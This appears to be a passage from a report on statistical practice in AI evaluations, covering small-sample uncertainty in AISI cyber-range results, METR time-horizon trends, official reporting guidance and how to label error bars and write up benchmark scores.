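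Six successes against three are weak evidence that the later checkpoint has a higher true success rate. If the two checkpoints were equally good and their nine successes were spread at random over the 20 attempts, a gap of three or more would arise 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). The later checkpoint would have needed nine successes for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

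Even comparing the earlier checkpoint's three successes with Opus 4.6's zero gives p = 0.21. The completed attempts prove that Mythos Preview can finish the attack, but they don't show that Opus 4.6 can't, or even that it succeeds less often.

AISI had other evidence for both comparisons. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, and a step count gives more information about each attempt than a pass or fail. The later checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. These results make it quite plausible that the later checkpoint is stronger, as AISI said, but they don't show how much stronger.

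AISI's chart of average steps shades the range from the worst run to the best. For three older models, the number of runs falls from 15 to five once an attempt exceeds 10 million tokens. If the results were normally distributed, that drop alone would narrow the expected range by about a third.

For some safety decisions, the difference between a 30% and a 60% success rate hardly matters. If attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of at least one success at a 30% rate and a 99% chance at 60%. Uncertainty about the lower limit matters more, since a true rate of 7% would give a chance of only about 30%. On a defended network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and prevent another attempt.

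### What zero successes leave open

If a model succeeds with probability p, it fails all n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

This is a one-sided 95% limit, so for ten attempts it is lower than the 31% in the previous table, which is from a two-sided interval. Ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. Ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failed attempts with no successes, or 30 billion tokens at AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt.

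The limit applies only to the exact model and setup that the evaluator tested. The earlier Mythos checkpoint never completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but a later checkpoint completed it in three of ten attempts. AISI had warned against taking the earlier failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before them. Failing every attempt at a task with sequential steps gives no information about the steps the model never reached.

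Zero successes can also come from scoring different pieces of work instead of repeated attempts. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. This result is stronger evidence the more designs they scored. By the same formula, zero useful designs out of five would be consistent with a true rate of up to 45%, and zero out of 50 with a rate of up to 6%.

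### Trends fitted to a few related models

METR also estimates how quickly time horizons double. The result depends heavily on the start date.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days (original suite) | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | none given | 17 times |

A 16-hour horizon would grow to 58 hours in a year at the slowest of these rates, and to more than 270 hours at the fastest. The interval for the trend since 2023 excludes a doubling time of 196 days, which is evidence that growth has become faster. But METR computes its intervals by resampling tasks, so they don't include uncertainty from the choice of models or start date.

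The January revision of the tasks shortened the trend's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The number of models matters as well. METR fits the trend to the logarithm of the horizon. If n models are evenly spaced over L years and scatter around the line with a standard deviation of s doublings, the standard error of the growth rate is roughly

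SE ≈ (s/L) × √(12/n)

Halving both the period and the number of models multiplies the standard error of a fitted trend's slope by 2.8. The Time Horizon 1.1 release in January included 11 models that set a record when they came out. If they were evenly spaced over three years, with a scatter of half a doubling around the trend line, a 131-day doubling time would have a 95% interval of about 116 to 150 days. With six models over a year and a half and the same scatter, an 89-day doubling time would have an interval of about 70 to 122 days. These intervals come from an exact calculation with the t distribution and assume that each model departs from the line independently.

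That assumption is doubtful because successive models from one developer share training data and methods, so they may depart from the trend together. All recent models' horizons also depend on the same few long tasks. If those tasks are easier for AI than their human times suggest, every recent horizon is too long and the trend looks steeper than it is. By contrast, an error that scaled all human times equally, such as doubling them, would scale every horizon by the same factor but leave the doubling time unchanged.

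The models aren't a random sample either. METR says it has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy risks. As of its May update, it had published no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Keeping only record-setting models adds another bias, because an overestimate is more likely to set a record. Suppose two models have the same true horizon and their estimates have independent errors as large as Mythos Preview's interval implies. The higher estimate would then be about 30% too long on average. The real effect is probably smaller, because models attempt the same tasks and their estimates therefore share much of their error.

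A constant doubling time may not mean constant progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their revised estimates for some models in this region fell outside METR's 95% intervals. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

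In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon for cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model, which is useful evidence that no single model's result drives the trend. This check can't detect an error that all the models share, and it is little guide to how new models will affect the estimate. AISI's estimate in November 2025 had been eight months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later far exceeded both trends.

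AISI also notes that METR's data give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The two organisations tested many of the same models, so their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on one set of tasks, but it is weaker evidence about how future models will perform.

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and it plans to have stronger security and monitoring by then, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how close the company was to that threshold. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate on the company's index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives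 the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8, which includes values on both sides of two.

The data came from one developer and included three unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an estimate made before the latest internal models were available was about 1.7. METR's overall range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3, is wider than the statistical interval. Benchmark scores measure only the total acceleration, while Anthropic's threshold concerns the part that AI causes. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside readers have to rely largely on METR's judgement.

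## What evaluation reports should show

A score of 23.9% on SWE-bench Verified could come from one run or from ten, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much it would change with different tasks or a different scaffold. Readers depend on the evaluator for this information. Public bodies have begun to publish advice on what reports should include, but little of it is legally binding.

### What official guidance asks for

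In January 2026, NIST released a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, along with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which called for comments by 31 March. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft and advises outside evaluators. The network has been renamed since its members tested Llama-3.1 405B. The bibliography of *Best Practice* includes a publication from May 2026 but still lists NIST AI 800-2 as an initial public draft.

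The table compares the two, using the parts of NIST's draft that Princeton University's researchers discuss in their comment on it.

| Topic | NIST AI 800-2 draft | International network |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Consider publishing results for each item as well as the total | Choose the number of items by power analysis where possible |
| Runs | Weigh the number of attempts per item against cost | Make several attempts per item and record the number |
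| Uncertainty | Consider variation from sampled answers and from the choice of items | Give standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals |
| Setup | Record the settings, and recognize that the analysis may not cover effects of the prompt or environment | Record the model version, provider, code version, prompts, settings and scoring |

The network sets no minimum number of items or attempts. Its guidance excludes interpreting results and evaluating agents, though the network says many of the practices also apply to agents. It therefore gives the least advice on agent evaluations, where scores vary most.

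Princeton's researchers want NIST to go further and ask that reports show how much each task's result varies between runs, and how the score changes when testers reword the prompts or alter the environment. They also want evaluators to say whether a claim concerns work that a person checks or work that nobody checks. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for checked work, but it will get ten tasks in a row right only 35% of the time if its errors are independent and the tasks are equally hard.

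The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a legal duty. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary, but it gives developers one way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance by other suitable methods, and the European Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk.

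According to the international network's summary, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means that a result must reflect the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, it must apply to real use, and another team must be able to reproduce it. A developer could hardly demonstrate reproducibility without recording the setup and the number of runs.

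The appendix also covers elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports with this requirement. One entry records flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Allowing five attempts makes sense in a test for dangerous abilities, since an attacker can also try again. But the report has to state the number of attempts next to the score, or readers could mistake it for the success rate on one attempt.

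### How developers label their error bars

Published charts often omit even the type of error bar shown. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* collects examples of such charts from developers and evaluators.

| Publisher | Label on the error bars |
|---|---|
| METR | 95% confidence interval |
| Google DeepMind, for a mathematics system | Standard error |
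| Epoch AI | Standard error, with a label in only two views of the data |
| Anthropic | "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" |
| Scale AI | None beside the "±" sign; "range" on the full leaderboard |

Anthropic's label gives the method used to compute the error bars but not the measure they show, so they could be standard errors or confidence intervals of any level. If "within problems" means that the software resampled the attempts and kept the problems fixed, the bars show only the uncertainty in accuracy on the benchmark's own problems and could be far too narrow for new ones.

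A good label for error bars needs only a few more words. In *FLYAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) had agents search 16,898 scientific papers for facts about 100 fruit-fly genes. They describe their error bars as 95% gene-bootstrap intervals, so readers know the confidence level and that the genes were resampled.

Arawjo picked his examples from charts he had come across, so they can't show how common each practice is. He also cites an audit of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16% included any statistical test. The share that reported uncertainty may be higher, because a paper can include an interval without a test.

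### Standard errors or 95% intervals on charts

A bar that extends one standard error either side of a score has about a 68% chance of containing the true value. Arawjo argues that viewers treat it as nearly certain to contain it. In his example, GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar doesn't touch the others, but the bars overlap once he redraws them as 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide.

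Standard errors are useful in a table because a reader can convert one into an interval at any confidence level, or combine it with another source of error, such as the variation between teams. Arawjo agrees that evaluators should report them and objects only to drawing them as bars. But the normal approximation fails on small benchmarks, so a reader can't safely convert a standard error into an interval there.

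Viewers also use the bars to compare models, and neither kind is reliable for that. Suppose two scores have equal standard errors, the bars extend k standard errors either side, and the models' item scores have a correlation of r. When the bars just touch, the difference between the scores, divided by its own standard error, is

z = k × √[2/(1 − r)]

| Correlation between item scores | p-value when standard-error bars touch | p-value when 95% bars touch |
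|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 0.01 | below 0.0001 |

If two models' scores are uncorrelated, a gap between their standard-error bars is weak evidence of a real difference, as Arawjo says. But Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular benchmarks. In the middle of that range, checking whether standard-error bars overlap happens to be about the right test for a real difference, while 95% bars can overlap even when one model is clearly ahead. Arawjo thinks some extra caution may be justified because benchmarks measure the underlying ability imperfectly.

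The 95% interval is the better choice for a chart because viewers read each error bar as the range where the score could lie. A report that claims one model beats another should also give the paired interval for the difference in their scores.

Arawjo would also draw the error bars differently. He cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014) in which viewers treated values inside an error bar as possible and values outside it as impossible. He proposes a bar that is solid up to the 95% limits and then fades, to 20% opacity at the 99% limits and 2% at the 99.9% limits. Fading may discourage all-or-nothing readings, but the bar still can't show uncertainty that the calculation left out.

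### What to print after three to five runs

The range, standard deviation and confidence interval each have an advantage when runs are few. The range requires no assumption about the distribution and is easy to understand. The standard deviation doesn't grow systematically with the number of runs, so it is easier to compare across reports. Only the confidence interval shows how precisely the runs estimate the mean. With only three runs, all three measures are unreliable.

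An evaluator with results for each item can do much better than any of these. If a system succeeds in cᵢ of m attempts at item i, an unbiased estimate of that item's within-item variance is

vᵢ = cᵢ(m − cᵢ)/[m(m − 1)]

and the standard deviation between runs is

√(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)/N

With three attempts per task, a task with mixed results adds 1/3 to the estimated variance of a run's total score, and every other task adds nothing. If 120 of 500 tasks have mixed results, the standard deviation between runs is √40/500, or 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 1.4. The 95% confidence interval for the mean score on the same tasks then extends 1.4 points either side. If it were calculated from only the three run totals, with the same standard deviation, it would extend 3.1 points either side.

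This method assumes that results on different tasks vary independently, so it would miss a server fault that lowered the score of a whole run. One reason to print the run totals too is that readers can use them to check this assumption.

### Every run or only a summary

When a model has only a few runs, a report should list each score, because a summary can be almost meaningless. *SaaS-Bench* shows three runs per model on an expense reimbursement task. Gemini scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70. The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.35, and the usual 95% interval would run from −0.56 to 1.16, although scores can only range from 0 to 1. The three scores are shorter to report and more informative. Listing every run also shows differences that best scores hide. Qwen matched Opus's best score of 0.80 but scored only 0.10 in another run.

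Listing every run's score lets readers check the arithmetic. *SWE-agent* lists the scores of all six of its repeated runs, which range from 17.33% to 18.67%, and reports a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points. That figure comes from dividing the sum of squared distances from the mean by six, the number of runs. Dividing by five, as is normal for a sample, gives 0.53. The error is small here, but with three runs it would make the standard deviation 18% too low.

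A mean and standard deviation can hide an unusual run, even with ten runs. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Its best run was 1.0 point above the mean and its worst was 2.6 points below. Bjarnason and colleagues tested each of their 12 sets of runs for normality, and only this one failed (p = 0.016). The failure may be chance, since at least one of 12 normal sets would produce a p-value that low about 18% of the time. Or something may have gone wrong in the low run, which a reader who sees only "31.4 ± 1.0" would have no reason to suspect.

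The main reason to use a summary is to save space. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs for each pairing it tested, too many for a results table. Run totals also don't measure consistency on individual tasks.

A report can present its results in a short table and a data file. The table gives the summary and, for up to about ten runs, the total for each run. The file gives the result of every attempt. Ten runs of 500 tasks produce only 5,000 pass-or-fail results, which readers can use to calculate pass^5, any kind of interval or a paired comparison with another agent. If the tasks are private, as the international network suggests to limit contamination, the file can identify them by number.

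### The best setup or the average one

The EU Code requires elicitation that matches the abilities of people who might misuse the model, which favours a strong setup. The international network thinks the setup should depend on the evaluation's purpose. It holds that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

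Evaluation reports should include results from more than the best setup. Princeton researchers found that agents often coped with broken tools but failed when someone worded the same request differently. Most users won't find the best wording, so the top score overstates how well agents will work for them.

Averaging over setups is a poor solution, because the result depends on which setups the evaluator included. Devstral-2 averages 49.2% over nano-agent and R2E-Gym, a score it would not get with either scaffold. A report should list each setup's score and choose the headline figure to suit the purpose. It should also give the number of setups the evaluator tried, since the best of 20 is more likely to be lucky than the best of two. The network likewise asks evaluators to record the settings they discarded.

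Searching for a good setup leaves fewer items for the final test. The network recommends tuning on one part of a benchmark and reporting results only on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the items for the final test, but it notes that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. For a 500-task benchmark, 20 to 30% is 100 to 150 tasks. At a success rate of 24%, the standard error of a single run would rise from 1.9 points to between 3.5 and 4.3. The report should give the number of items in the final test, not the number in the whole benchmark.

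### A model entry

For Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym, Bjarnason and colleagues report nearly everything a full entry needs: the mean, the standard deviation, the lowest and highest runs, and the main settings. They give no confidence interval, so the two intervals below come from the calculations in earlier sections.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold |
| Items | All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, scored by automated tests |
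| Runs | 10, with one attempt per task in each |
| Mean score | 23.9% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 1.4 points |
| 95% confidence interval, same 500 tasks | 22.9 to 24.9% |
| 95% confidence interval, new tasks of the same kind | 21.2 to 26.6% |
| Lowest and highest of the 10 runs | 21.4% and 26.4% |
| Model settings | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, context limit of 65,536 tokens |
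| Scaffold settings | Default configuration, up to 100 tool calls |
| Hosting | vLLM software on eight A100 GPUs |
| Exclusions | None mentioned |
| Not varied | Prompt and evaluator |

Top-p and top-k restrict sampling to the more probable tokens. To meet the network's record-keeping standard, the entry would also need to include the exact versions of the model and the code.

The two intervals need separate rows because, as NIST stresses, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are different quantities. The interval for new tasks assumes the 500 tasks are independent. Allowing for correlation between tasks from the same repository would widen it to at least 20 to 28%.

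The interval of 21.2 to 26.6% nearly matches the range from the lowest run to the highest, but this is a coincidence. More runs would tend to widen the range and narrow the interval.

The row for exclusions should give the number of crashes, because evaluators score them differently. Zhang and colleagues give a failed or empty run a score of zero, whereas Epoch AI usually removes provider errors before it publishes a result. If an agent solves 60 items, fails 30 and crashes on 10, it scores 60% under the first rule and 67% under the second. Either rule can be right, depending on who is responsible for the crashes, and readers who know the number of crashes can work out both scores.

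In running text, the entry could be shortened to two sentences: "Over ten runs with R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B solved an average of 23.9% of the 500 tasks (95% confidence interval for similar new tasks, 21.2 to 26.6%). Single-run scores ranged from 21.4 to 26.4%."

### Entries for a single run and for a range

Suppose the evaluator had stopped after one run, in which the agent solved 120 tasks.

| Field | Entry |
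|---|---|
| Items and runs | 500 tasks, 1 run |
| Score | 24.0% (120 of 500) |
| 95% confidence interval, new tasks of the same kind | 20.5 to 27.9% (Wilson) |
| Standard deviation between runs | Not estimated |
| Lowest and highest run | Not applicable |
| Setup and exclusions | As in the full entry |

This entry has one interval instead of two because one run is not enough to separate the variation between runs from the variation between tasks. The interval can also be used for the same 500 tasks, though it is wider than necessary for them. Writing "not estimated" is better than leaving a blank, which a reader might take to mean that the runs did not vary.

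Reporting a range across evaluators or models requires different fields. The next table uses the reading test that three institutes gave to Llama-3.1 405B, and the scores of the three models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested with R2E-Gym.

| Field | Range across evaluators | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7% (F1) | 23.9, 34.4 and 34.9% |
| Count | 3 institutes | 3 models |
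| How they were chosen | Members of one international network | Open models, two of them trained for coding |
| What differed | Instructions and worked examples | Model, temperature and hosting |
| What they shared | Model and benchmark | Scaffold, tasks and evaluator; DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B |
| Error of each value | Standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 points for two institutes | Standard error of about 0.5 points for the same tasks |
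| Confidence level of the range | None | None |

The last row is meant to prevent the most likely misreading, that the lowest and highest values are the limits of a 95% interval. Even if a fourth institute were exchangeable with the first three, its score would have only a 50% chance of falling between 73.3% and 82.7%.

### Matching the wording to the counts

Some readers see only the sentence above a table, so the wording of the claim in that sentence should also depend on the counts in the table.

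| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 500 tasks | "solved 120 of 500 tasks in one run" | "consistently solves a quarter of tasks" |
| 10 runs of 500 tasks, 1 scaffold | "averaged 23.9% with R2E-Gym" | "Qwen3-32B's coding ability is 23.9%" |
| 52 runs of 1 task | "results on this task varied widely" | "the agent is unreliable at programming" |
| 3 models | "the three models we tested" | "current models" |
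| 0 successes in 10 attempts | "did not succeed in ten attempts" | "can't do the task" |

*Identical Runs, Different Results* shows that a study can have many runs but too few tasks. By the formula for the next value, a 53rd run of its task would fall between the lowest and highest of the first 52 about 96% of the time. But with only one task, the study couldn't show how variable an agent was at programming in general.

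The wording of a claim should match the evidence for it. One valid success is enough to write that a model "can" do a task, but "usually does" requires a success rate whose whole uncertainty interval lies above 50%. "Improved" requires an interval for the difference that excludes zero. If the claim extends to new tasks, that interval must also include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.
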